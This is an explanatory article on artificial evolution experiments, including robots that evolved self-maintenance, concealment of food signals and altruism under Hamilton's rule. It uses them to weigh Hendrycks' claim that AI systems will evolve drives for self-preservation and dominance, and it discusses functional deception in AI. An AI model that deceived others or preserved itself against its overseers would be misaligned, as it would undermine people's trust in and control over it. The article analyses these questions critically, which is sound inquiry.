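# What artificial evolution experiments show about the drives that designed selection produces

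## How artificial evolution works and what counts as a drive

Artificial evolution is the repeated copying, variation and selection of robot controllers, computer programs or simulated creatures. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that such a process might produce intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design. Researchers have since used it to build things and to watch evolution happen under conditions they set. Watching it can help researchers study whether drives such as self-preservation, rivalry and care for kin come with selection itself or only with certain pressures, such as those that social animals faced.

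Artificial evolution experiments bear on a current dispute about AI. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection and will therefore acquire drives to preserve themselves, dominate and hoard resources. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this does not follow as long as people direct the process. Much of the dispute depends on what selection requires and on what counts as a "drive" in a machine with a dozen artificial neurons.

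### One generation, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm is the program that runs the cycle. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe the usual form for robots. Each robot has a genome, a string of characters or numbers that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network. This network is the robot's controller, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. In the first generation, the genome values are random, so the robots behave randomly.

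In a simple invented example, a two-wheeled robot has one light sensor on the left and one on the right. Two numbers in its genome set how strongly each sensor is connected to the wheel on its own side and to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more than the right one. If the same-side connections are stronger, the left wheel turns faster and the robot veers right, away from the lamp. Stronger crossed connections make it veer left, towards the lamp. A charging pad lies under the lamp, and the robot's score is the number of seconds it spends on the pad in a 60-second trial.

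| Robot | Origin | Same-side strength | Crossed strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| C | random | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 |
| D | random | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15 |
| E | first number from C, second from D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 29 |
| F | first number from D, second from C, one mutation | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11 |
| G | copy of C, one mutation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 |
| H | copy of D, one mutation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 25 |

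The program runs a trial for each of the first four robots. Selection then keeps the genomes of C and D and discards the other two. Recombination mixes the parents' numbers to make E and F, while G and H start as plain copies. Mutation adds small random changes. For example, F's same-side strength drops from an inherited 0.6 to 0.5. The four children replace their parents and go through the same trial. The average score rises from 11 to 20, although F does worse than both of its parents and G does worse than C. The program repeats the cycle for dozens or thousands of generations.

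*The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes several alternatives to picking the top half as parents. Under roulette-wheel selection, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, so C would have a 48 per cent chance at each draw and A still about 5 per cent. Under tournament selection, the program draws a small group at random and picks the highest scorer. Rules that favour high scorers less strongly keep more variety in the population but take longer to converge.

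Real experiments work in much the same way, with larger numbers. Floreano and Keller describe one in which researchers evolved three populations of 80 controllers for a small wheeled robot in a looping maze, scoring them on how efficiently they moved through it. Within 100 generations, most of the robots drove without collisions. They also drove at about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. Their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and the robots hit walls when the researchers forced them to go faster. The preference for moderate speed, which no one had written into the score, came from the combination of the score, the body and the maze.

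### What natural selection requires

Biologists often state the conditions for evolution by natural selection in the words of the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (phenotypic variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
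3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness).

The lamp robots meet all three conditions, and removing any one of them stops the process. If all four robots start with the same genome and nothing mutates, there are no differences to select. If the program picks parents at random, good steerers become more common only by luck. If each child gets a new random genome, no improvement carries over to the next generation.

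None of the conditions requires fighting or scarcity. Lewontin says explicitly that competition for a resource in short supply is not part of the argument, and his example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Suppose that one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After three hours, a single cell of the fast strain has become 512 and a single cell of the slow strain 64, so the fast strain makes up 89 per cent of the total without having taken anything from the slow one. Natural selection can also act on things that have no behaviour, and therefore no drives. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules and some copies came out altered. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled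 every minute.

So the strongest form of the claim, that selection by itself produces drives, is false. Selection guarantees only that types that leave more copies become more common. Rivalry as a behaviour also needs individuals that meet and a way for one to gain from another's loss, which an experimenter may or may not provide. A defender of the claim can answer that the broth eventually runs out, and that everyone in a finite world competes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the conditions for evolution, which puts "competition" in brackets beside differential fitness. But this competition is for places in the next generation, and robots A and B lost theirs to C and D without ever meeting them.

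Boudry and Friederich stress that meeting Lewontin's conditions is also a matter of degree, so two populations can both count as evolving by natural selection and still be very different. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully their members are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. For AI, they consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents steer the process.

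### Selection with a score and selection without one

A fitness function is an explicit score that determines which individuals the program copies into the next generation. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where the breeder mates the fastest or the smallest animals, depending on which trait the breeder wants. In implicit selection there is no score, and whatever survives and copies itself becomes more common, as in nature. In the digital version, the evolving programs compete for artificial nutrients, processor time to copy their own code, or memory to write the copies into.

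Two research fields divide roughly along this line. Evolutionary robotics evolves the bodies and controllers of real or simulated robots, mostly using fitness functions. According to the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), it aims to design better robots and to test hypotheses about evolution that biologists cannot test on slow-breeding animals. Artificial life tries to create programs with properties like those of living organisms. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann's search for self-replicating cellular automata, patterns on a grid that copy themselves by simple rules. Many of its researchers hope for open-ended evolution, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as a system producing new and more complex outcomes without settling down. Tierra and Avida, two well-known worlds of self-copying programs,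 belong to this tradition.

Experiments that don't score behaviour are still artificial, because their designers set the conditions that determine which behaviours spread. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes one such system, mEDEA, in which robots move around an arena and continually broadcast their genomes over a short distance. When a robot's lifetime runs out, it picks at random one of the genomes it has received, mutates it and starts a new life under its control. Genomes that make a robot roam reach more receivers, so roaming spreads, although no one has rewarded it. But the designers chose the short broadcast range, and roaming would bring no advantage if every broadcast covered the whole arena. They also fixed the length of a life, so no genome can spread by keeping its robot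 going for longer.

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, describes a more recent system that has no fitness function and lets agents live or die by physical constraints. By her measure of lasting genetic change, evolution kept going in 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations each, though the complexity of the agents stopped rising in all seven. The constraints include a continuing penalty on each genome, part of which is 0.005 times its length to the power of 1.5. That part is 5 units for a genome of length 100 and 40 for one of length 400, so Sharma's choice of formula gives short genomes an advantage. A separate rule tightens or loosens the constraints to keep the share of viable agents between 70 and 90 per cent. This too is designed selection, even without a score, because an experimenter has set the environment and the rules of reproduction.

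Experimenters also choose the rule that decides which individuals die. de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, evolved simulated robots to travel as far as possible over rough ground in 30 seconds, with 200 parents and 200 offspring in each generation. In one condition the best 200 of the 400 survived, so a good robot could stay in the population indefinitely. In the other, the offspring replaced all the parents, which kept the population more varied. A robot could not stay in the population by protecting itself under either rule, because the first selected only for distance covered and the second removed every parent regardless of what it did.

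Implicit selection, as the term is used here, involves no score. It differs from what roboticists call an "implicit fitness function", which Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* explains is a score with few components, leaving open how the robot should earn it.

### The pressures that social animals faced

Humans and other social animals evolved among kin, rivals and predators. They dealt repeatedly with the same individuals, had reputations to lose, and were often short of food. These conditions make up the ancestral social ecology. In nature they occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced which drive, but an experimenter can vary them separately.

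| Pressure | To keep it | To remove it | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin | Put clones or siblings in one group | Mix genomes at random across groups | Make relatives compete for the same few places |
| Rivals | Score individuals that share an arena | Test each robot alone | Give the whole group a single shared score |
| Repeated dealings | Keep the same partners together | Draw new partners for each meeting | End a partnership after a helpful act |
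| Reputation | Make individuals and their past acts recognisable | Make all robots look alike | Send food to those with a bad record |
| Predators | Evolve a hunter alongside | Leave hunters out | Raise the score of prey that let themselves be caught |
| Scarce food | Supply few items | Replace each item as soon as a robot takes it | Make collecting food costly |

Several of these manipulations appear in published work. Floreano and Keller describe foraging experiments in which the same robots faced the same task in groups of either clones or unrelated individuals. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated robots had to find food and mates. The experimenters placed them in random groups of four, three times in a life of 288 seconds, so they had no lasting companions. In a scored extension of mEDEA, Haasdijk and colleagues had 100 simulated robots collect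 pucks. Whenever a robot picked one up, a new one appeared at a random spot, so the supply never ran down.

Scarcity is the hardest pressure to remove where programs copy themselves, because memory is finite and copies fill it. Experimenters can also introduce pressures without meaning to. In preliminary runs by de Bruin and colleagues, robots kept growing until the researchers capped bodies at 20 modules. They suspect that adding a module disturbs a working body less than other mutations do, so robots that had just grown tended to score well. An observer might have taken this growth for a drive to accumulate.

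Floreano and Keller recount two experiments that bear on self-preservation. In the first, a robot had a simulated battery that ran flat after 50 steps of a 150-step trial, and it could recharge by crossing a black patch in one corner, the nest. The score rewarded fast wheels and distance from the walls, but not battery charge. After 200 generations the best robots explored widely, returned to the nest when about 10 per cent of their charge remained, and left again at once. Something very like self-maintenance had evolved because a robot with a flat battery stops scoring. The second experiment pitted predator robots against prey robots. Some generations into one run, the predators had become so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, since they nearly always made the catch before they could hit one. Selection built up one kind of self-protection and let another decay,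 depending on whether exhaustion or damage would have lowered the robot's score.

### Three senses of "drive"

Such robots are easy to describe in terms of motives. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg studied this temptation in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, whose simplest machines are wired much like the lamp robots above. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) shows his vehicle 2A moving away from a light and his vehicle 2B moving towards it. Braitenberg named the first "fear" and the second "aggression", though he knew they contained only a few connections.

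The word "drive" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The weakest sense is a behavioural drive, a standing tendency to approach, avoid or do something, which an observer identifies from behaviour alone. An experimenter can show that robot C has a behavioural drive towards light by varying the lamp's position and the robot's starting heading, and checking that the robot approaches the lamp when it is on but not when it is off. Nearly all the evolved drives in the robotics literature are behavioural drives.

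A reward-based drive is an inherited internal signal that an agent learns to increase. It might be a bonus for brightness or a penalty for seeing a predator. A test for such a drive has to reveal learning. Suppose an experimenter swaps the leads to the robot's two wheels. Robot C will now steer away from the lamp and keep doing so indefinitely, because it cannot detect the error. A robot with a learning rule and an inborn brightness signal would also steer the wrong way at first, but over further trials it would relearn its steering and return to the light. If the experimenter then reversed the sign of the signal and changed nothing else, the robot should gradually learn to avoid the lamp.

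A robot that learns has not necessarily inherited its reward. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, simulated robots learned during their lives to visit a series of target points, but the experimenters supplied the measure of success that guided this learning and used the same measure to decide which robots reproduced. A reward is the robot's own in the relevant sense only if it is encoded in the genome and open to selection, as in the experiments that evolve reward weights.

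In the most demanding sense, a drive is a represented goal. The agent acts because it has an internal record that the action leads to an outcome, and because it currently values that outcome. Psychologists test for this in animals. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives the standard definition, on which an action is goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to the outcome changes and when the value of the outcome changes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for each condition. In contingency degradation, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the food whether or not it presses, and it then presses less. In devaluation, a rat learns two actions for two rewards, and the experimenter then makes one reward less valuable to it, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of it.

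The devaluation test is convincing because of its timing. *Investigating habits* describes an early version in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and later, away from the lever, received the reward together with a drug that caused nausea. When they returned to the lever, which now gave no reward, they pressed it less, unless their earlier training had been very long. A reflex would not have weakened, because the animals had never experienced pressing followed by sickness. Those that pressed less must have combined two things they had learned separately.

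In a version of this test for the lamp robot, the robot first approaches the lamp and charges on the pad. In a separate room without a lamp, it then learns that charging from such a pad now damages its battery. Finally, the experimenter returns it to the lamp, with the pad switched off, and watches its first response. A robot with a represented goal should hold back at once. A purely reward-based learner would drive to the lamp as usual and change only after new bad experiences there, and Robot C would never change.

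This test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A full battery is a poor way to devalue charging, because evolution may have built a connection that weakens light-seeking when the battery sensor reads high. The robots that returned to their nest at 10 per cent charge had a battery sensor and would probably pass a test that used a full battery. Floreano and Keller report that those robots had neurons that combined location with battery level, somewhat like the place cells of a rat. This is good evidence for an internal map, but not that the robots represented recharging as an outcome to aim at. The test therefore has to devalue charging in a way that the robot's ancestors never met. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, so a single failed test does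 not rule out a goal.

### Why the selection criterion is not the agent's drive

The experimenter uses the scores in the table to select robots, but robot C never receives its score of 21. It has no sensor for the score, and the program compares the four scores only after C's trial is over. C has a pair of connection strengths that happened to produce a good score in that room. The experimenter selected for time on the charging pad, but the tendency that evolved was steering towards light. If the experimenter moves the pad to a dark corner, descendants of C will drive to the lamp and sit there, scoring nothing. Floreano and Keller call this a major issue in their field, because evolved robots often rely on peculiarities of the environment in which they evolved and their performance drops sharply where those are missing.

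The nest experiment shows the same gap between score and behaviour in a real robot. The scoring formula rewarded speed and distance from walls, yet the robots evolved a habit of returning to a corner when low on charge, although a robot earns very little there. An observer would not have predicted this habit from the formula alone, and could not have worked out the formula from the behaviour alone.

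Philosophers of biology make a related distinction between replicators and interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a replicator as something that passes on copies of itself, and an interactor as a cohesive whole that deals with the environment and so makes some replicators spread more than others. In mEDEA the genome is the replicator and the robot is the interactor. Genomes spread by being copied, but the robots carrying them have no tendency towards copying as such, only a tendency to move about. Saying that these robots "want to reproduce" would mistake the spread of genomes through the population for a drive in the individual robot.

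An experimenter can narrow the gap by giving the agent its own score as a reward during its life, as in the study with the target points. The agent then has a signal to increase that tracks the criterion, but it still learns whatever behaviour raised that signal in its own trials. A lamp robot trained this way would still drive to the lamp on the first day after someone moved the pad.

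## Robots that evolved misleading signals about food

The lamp robots competed only for places in the next generation, and none of them could affect another's score. Robots that share an arena can affect each other's scores, so selection also acts on how each robot affects the others. Researchers in Lausanne studied this in groups of ten robots that searched for food and could switch on a blue light. The score counted only time spent at food or poison. Under one of four breeding schemes, the robots still evolved to shine their lights mostly away from the food, while most populations continued to approach blue light. The researchers called this deception in 2007, but by 2009, after looking more closely, they described it mainly as concealment, which is a weaker finding about what competition produces.

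### Deception without intention

Functional deception is signalling that selection favoured because it misleads others. The term doesn't imply intention. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, gives the example of great tits, whose false alarm calls scare other birds away from a crowded food source. This habit could spread whether or not any tit understands what other birds believe. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) contrasts functional deception with intentional deception, in which the signaller means to cause a false belief. It adopts the functional sense for AI because that sense doesn't require establishing what a system intends.

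A signal can mislead without being a lie, since a liar must believe that what it asserts is false. Misleading others also requires more than withholding information, because a bird that keeps quiet about food it has found gives the others nothing false to act on.

It is hard to tell misleading from withholding information when the signal is a lamp that is sometimes on and sometimes off. Mitri's glossary defines deceptive and unreliable signals by comparisons that an experimenter can make. A signal is deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it. It is merely unreliable if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than receivers of a cue, which is information that an animal or robot gives off by accident.

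Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds to find food when it cannot see any lights, and 12 seconds when it can see other robots flashing at random while they feed. If the others go dark at the food and the search takes 16 seconds, their light has become unreliable, but the robot is still better off seeing it. If the search instead takes 25 seconds, the robot would be better off blind to the light. The light then counts as deceptive, provided that it evolved because of this effect.

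### The arena and the controller

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed ten robots at random in a square arena three metres on a side, with a "food" source and a "poison" source near opposite corners. Both sources glowed red, and the robots could see the glow from anywhere. They could tell the two apart only on arrival, when sensors under the body detected grey paper beneath the food or black paper beneath the poison. Each trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for each step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison, and its score was the total over ten trials.

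Each robot also had a ring around its body that could light up blue. Using the light carried no penalty in itself, but only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that drew the others to the food risked losing its place.

The controller had ten inputs and three outputs. Two inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight gave the amount of red and of blue in each quarter of the robot's view. Every input fed directly into every output, which makes 30 connections, and the genome consisted of their strengths, each between −1 and 1. (Mitri's thesis and the 2009 paper count 33, because they include an eleventh input with a constant value.) The program computed each output as

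output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the connection strengths, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks. The third controlled the light, which was on whenever the output was above zero.

A single negative connection in such a controller is enough to make a robot look secretive. Suppose, for simplicity, that red light adds 0.1 to the sum for the light output wherever the robot is, and that the connection from the food sensor has a strength of −0.8. Away from the food the sum is 0.1, so the light is on. At the food the sensor reads 1, the sum drops to −0.7 and the light goes out, so it doesn't give away the food's location. When the robot leaves, the sensor reading fades by 5 per cent per step, and the light comes back on after about two seconds.

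### Four breeding schemes

The researchers varied the relatedness of robots within a colony and the level of selection. A colony consisted either of ten clones or of ten robots no more related than ten picked at random. Each population had 100 colonies, or 1,000 robots. Under individual selection, the 200 best robots became the parents of the next generation, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, the parents were all the robots in the 20 colonies with the best average performance, including the poor foragers in those colonies.

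The researchers ran each of the four combinations for 500 generations in 20 replicates, which were separate populations that started from new random genomes. They also ran every combination with the blue lights disabled. The two percentages in the table come from Mitri's thesis.

| Colony members | Selection of | Lighting that evolved | Colony score compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
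| Clones | Colonies | Near the food in 12 replicates, near the poison in 8 | 14.1 per cent higher |
| Clones | Individuals | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Away from the food in all 20 replicates | 4.7 per cent lower |

Robots in every scheme became competent foragers. Even with the lights disabled, more than half of them found the food within 30 seconds. The science writer Carl Zimmer gives approximate scores for these dark colonies in *Evolving Robotspeak* (2007): 200 for clones under colony selection, 170 for clones under individual selection, 160 for unrelated robots under individual selection, and 120 for unrelated robots under colony selection. The last figure is low probably because colony selection copies weak robots along with their strong companions. Unrelated robots under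 individual selection scored lower with their misleading lights than the same kind of colony did in the dark, but the gap between 160 and 120 is large enough that they still seem to have collected more food than unrelated robots under colony selection, which signalled honestly.

### Two honest codes

Among clones under colony selection, some populations evolved to signal food with blue light, and others to signal poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling populations and moved away from it in seven of the eight poison-signalling ones. The food-signalling populations scored higher, averaging 259.6 against 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and its companions can see the blue light even when the feeding crowd blocks the food's red glow.

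Yet none of the eight poison-signalling populations switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. A mutant that lit up at the food would have kept its companions away from the food, because they avoided blue light, and a mutant that approached blue light would have driven onto the poison. Switching required both changes at once. Some populations did switch where the poison code was weaker. In the two mixed schemes, robots lit up only 18 to 24 per cent of the time when on the poison, compared with 82 per cent among clones under colony selection, and four populations in the mixed schemes changed to signalling food.

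### How light came to mislead

In all 20 replicates, unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up when far from the food, rather than developing either code. Floreano and colleagues explain this by a sequence of changes, each of which made the next one advantageous.

At first the robots flash blue light at random. Selection soon favours those that find the food and stay there, so the flashing becomes densest around the food, although no robot is signalling anything. A robot that happens to steer towards blue light now finds food sooner, and this attraction spreads through the population. Once most robots approach blue light, flashing near the food attracts rivals. Robots that stay dark at the food and light up elsewhere face less crowding there, and they leave more copies. In a separate test of the early part of this sequence, the researchers forced robots to flash at random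 throughout, and the robots did evolve to approach blue light.

The same sequence could begin among clones, but it would stop before the last step. If a clone loses its place at the food to a companion, a robot with an identical genome collects the points. Under colony selection, points that one robot loses to another leave the colony's average unchanged. Only the unrelated robots under individual selection had nothing to gain from a companion's points. Hamilton's rule, the standard theory of when selection favors helping relatives, formalizes this condition.

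This explanation doesn't account for why robots in 17 of the 20 replicates were still drawn to light. If light mostly came from places without food, they should have evolved to ignore or avoid it. Floreano and colleagues measured the attraction by putting a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary lit one and checking whether it had moved closer after ten steps. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so in 2007 one possible explanation was that the robots were slow to lose a habit that was no longer useful.

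### Concealment rather than a lure

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, went back to this one scheme and measured how much the blue light gave away. At every step until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most to least blue and noted which quarter contained the food. Let p₁ be the share of steps in which the food lay in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share for the second bluest, and so on. Their information index is

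I = (H_max − H) / H_max, with H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and H_max is its largest possible value, ln 4, or about 1.39. The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the blue light completely determines which quarter it is in. If the food were in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent, the index would be 0.12.

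The index rose quickly as robots gathered at the food, peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, and then fell steeply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In a comparison experiment, where every robot's light came on half the time regardless of its genome, attraction to blue light kept growing.

These measurements fit concealment better than a lure. Mitri and colleagues report that lighting fell more steeply near the food than elsewhere. If the robots had been evolving a lure, they should have lit up more often away from the food than they did when flashing at random, but the researchers report no such rise. Concealment also benefits a robot more directly, because going dark while feeding immediately keeps rivals away from its place. A robot that shines in an empty corner is not feeding, and benefits only if the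 food is less crowded when it gets there. In her thesis, Mitri concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information.

The measurements also help explain the puzzle of the 17 replicates. By the end of the runs, robots at the food had their blue lights on about 12 per cent of the time. Suppose that eight robots are feeding and two are still searching, and that a searching robot is lit half of the time. Each searcher then sees, on average, about one lit robot at the food (8 × 0.12 = 0.96) and 0.5 lit robots elsewhere. Following blue light would lead it to the food about two times in three. So a robot could still benefit from approaching blue light, even though each robot at the food was rarely lit.

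The remaining attraction was slight. Mitri and colleagues scored it by subtracting retreats from approaches and dividing by the number of tests. The average after generation 36 was 0.06, equivalent to 53 approaches and 47 retreats in 100 tests. When light was random, the average was 0.2, or 60 approaches and 40 retreats.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri and colleagues had expected selection to remove the information altogether, but some remained. They argue that as the light became less informative, robots responded to it less. A robot that lit up at the food then attracted fewer rivals and lost fewer points, which weakened selection against lighting up there. The direct evidence for this link is modest. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more strongly attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged 0.13 and was significant in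 11 of the 20 populations.

Mutation kept producing robots that lit up. Each of the 264 bits in a genome had a 1 per cent chance of mutating, so only about 7 per cent of offspring had no mutations. The researchers tested mutation's role by cutting mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250. The share of time robots spent lit near the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent, but neither the information index nor the robots' attraction to light changed. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and crowded more densely around the food, which made up for their flashing less often.

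The populations therefore stayed very mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half of the time. On balance, 32.6 per cent moved away from blue light, and 36.1 per cent were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

The best evidence for real deception is that colonies with lights scored 4.7 per cent less than colonies without them. By Mitri's own definition, deception leaves receivers worse off than they would be without the signal. She, however, attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with extreme responses to blue light, whose average score was close to zero. But removing these robots would raise the average by only about 2.3 per cent, so they can account for roughly half of the shortfall. Some of the rest may have arisen because misleading light lowered the scores of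 ordinary robots. The 2009 analysis supports concealment as the main result but does not rule out a smaller element of deception.

### "Learned to lie"

Press reports made the robots sound much more like people. In *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, Abrams describes cheaters that lit up to tell the others that the poison was food, while they fed in the dark. Despite the title, the robots did not learn, since each robot's connection strengths stayed the same throughout its trials and only the mix of genomes changed between generations. Blue light also had no fixed meaning that a robot could assert falsely, because it accompanied food in some populations and poison in others. Abrams also writes of heroes that died to warn their companions, but no robot died during a trial. Robots lost points for being at the poison, whether or not they were lit.

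The 2007 experiment included no outsiders. Clones met only their own clones, and the robots that misled others were unrelated members of a single colony. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) wrongly says that clans of related robots lured away outsiders that the researchers had introduced. This mistake makes a result about competition among unrelated individuals look like one about loyalty to kin and hostility to strangers. A research paper, *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), makes a similar mistake when it describes "teams of robots" misleading their competitors.

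Other accounts are more careful. Zimmer explains the four schemes well, though he says that robots followed the misleading light even when they had to abandon their food, which the paper does not report. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, explains well why the robots never went completely dark, but uses "deceive" where the researchers write about concealing and suppressing information.

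According to another account, robots turned on their lights at the food and then drove behind it to hide from their rivals. This account comes from a personal communication and appears in neither the 2007 nor the 2009 paper. Some robots may well have ended up behind the food, but their controllers had no input indicating what other robots could see.

Nearly all of the evolution took place in a physics-based simulation, and the researchers loaded evolved genomes into real robots only at the end. In a single real arena, testing one generation of 100 colonies in ten one-minute trials each takes almost 17 hours, so 500 generations of one population would have taken most of a year.

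### A drive to deceive, or a habit of one arena?

The unrelated robots had a behavioural drive to keep their lights off at the food. This drive evolved from random starting points in population after population, even though light was not part of the score, so this kind of competition produces it dependably.

The robots' tendency to go dark at food is much harder to describe as a drive to deceive, because it concerns food and light and may not involve other robots. The camera inputs carried only red and blue, so a robot could detect an unlit rival only when the rival blocked the glow behind it. Testing an evolved robot alone in the arena could show whether the presence of others matters. The robot in the worked example would still go dark at the food, even with no other robot to mislead. A robot that went dark only when others were present would be a better candidate for a drive to deceive,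 but neither paper reports such a test.

The tendency also depended on how the researchers bred the robots. With the same bodies, arena and scoring rule, the other three schemes produced light that helped companions find food or avoid poison. Misleading light evolved only when the robots were unrelated and the program selected them one by one. All four schemes involved selection and rivalry over limited space, so these were not enough to produce it. Mitri and colleagues compare the outcome to a rodent on the forest floor, which cannot move without making noise that an owl might hear. Selection can favour rodents that move more quietly, but that is no reason to infer that rodents have a drive to deceive owls.

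It is uncertain how far even the concealment extends beyond this arena. Like the lamp robots, these robots may have depended on particular features of their arena, which had one food source with space for eight robots and a crowd whose lights were visible from a distance. The real robots behaved like the simulated ones, which shows that the simulator was accurate but not that the behaviour would persist in a different environment. Mitri proposes several variations for future work, including deducting points when robots use their lights, which would probably lead them to keep their lights off everywhere and not only at the food. Another variation is to provide several food sources. She expects that robots would then prefer places with a moderate crowd, because a large one would mean that the food was already taken. A feeding robot might then gain by leaving its light on, since a bright enough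 crowd would keep newcomers away.

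## When evolved robots cooperate: relatedness and the level of selection

In the blue-light experiments of 2007, clones signalled honestly whether the program selected individual robots or whole colonies, but unrelated robots did so only when it selected whole colonies. Most social animals fall between these two extremes of relatedness. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, predicts how closely related individuals must be for altruism to start spreading. Researchers in Lausanne tested the rule on 500 populations of simulated robots and found that altruism started spreading at the relatedness it predicts. Poultry breeders have changed how many birds die from pecking and fighting by changing which birds they cage together and whether they select single birds or whole cages.

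### Hamilton's rule

Selection favours a helpful act if

rb > c

Here c is the reproduction that the helper gives up, and b is the extra reproduction that the recipients gain. Robot experiments measure both in points of score. Relatedness, r, measures how much more genetically similar the helper and the recipients are than random members of the population. It is 0 for strangers and 1 for clones.

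Suppose a robot brings in a food item. If it keeps the item, it earns 3 points. If it shares the item, it earns nothing and its companions receive a total benefit (b) of 12 points. With a relatedness (r) of 0.75, rb is 9, more than the 3 points the robot gives up, so sharing should spread. With a relatedness of 0.1, rb is 1.2, so sharing should disappear. At 0.25, rb equals 3 and selection favours neither keeping nor sharing.

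A robot loses 3 points each time it shares, but the genome that makes it share can still gain. If three quarters of the robot's companions carry copies of that genome, those copies receive 9 of the 12 points, for a net gain of 6. But if every robot in every group had the same genome, sharing could not make that genome more common, because there would be no other genome for it to replace.

### Altruism, mutual benefit and motives

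Floreano and Keller call a helpful act cooperation if it increases the reproductive success of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism if it reduces the helper's. They describe an experiment that produced both. Ten robots the size of sugar cubes pushed tokens towards a white wall. A small token, which one robot could move, earned 1 point for that robot alone. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned 1 point for every robot in the group.

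When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them in all 20 replicates. Each robot gained a point it could not have earned alone, and cooperation that benefits every participant in this way can evolve without relatedness. When the arena held both large and small tokens, unrelated robots specialised in small ones, while clones mostly pushed large ones. Pushing a large token was now altruistic, because a robot could have earned the same point more easily with a small one.

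Neither definition includes a motive. These robots, which had fewer than 15 neurons, had a behavioural drive to push large tokens towards a white wall. A robot with a motive to help would also have to detect whether its companions gained, and change its behaviour when they stopped. These robots could sense nearby objects and the colour of the walls, but not any robot's score.

### Five hundred populations

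Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, adapted the token task so that they could set the costs and benefits exactly. Each group of eight simulated robots had to push eight food items to the white wall of an arena 50 centimetres square. Two of the controller's outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the item or shared it. A kept item was worth c to the robot that had pushed it, while a shared item was worth b, divided equally among the other seven.

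The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones. For a relatedness of 0.75, they grouped seven robots that shared one genome with an eighth that had a different one. Each of the seven has six clones among its seven companions, and the eighth has none, so the chance that a random companion is a clone is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. Other mixtures gave values of about 0.25 and 0.5, while groups of eight random robots gave 0 and groups of eight clones gave 1. The robots looked alike and had no memory of past meetings, so they could not direct help to their own clones.

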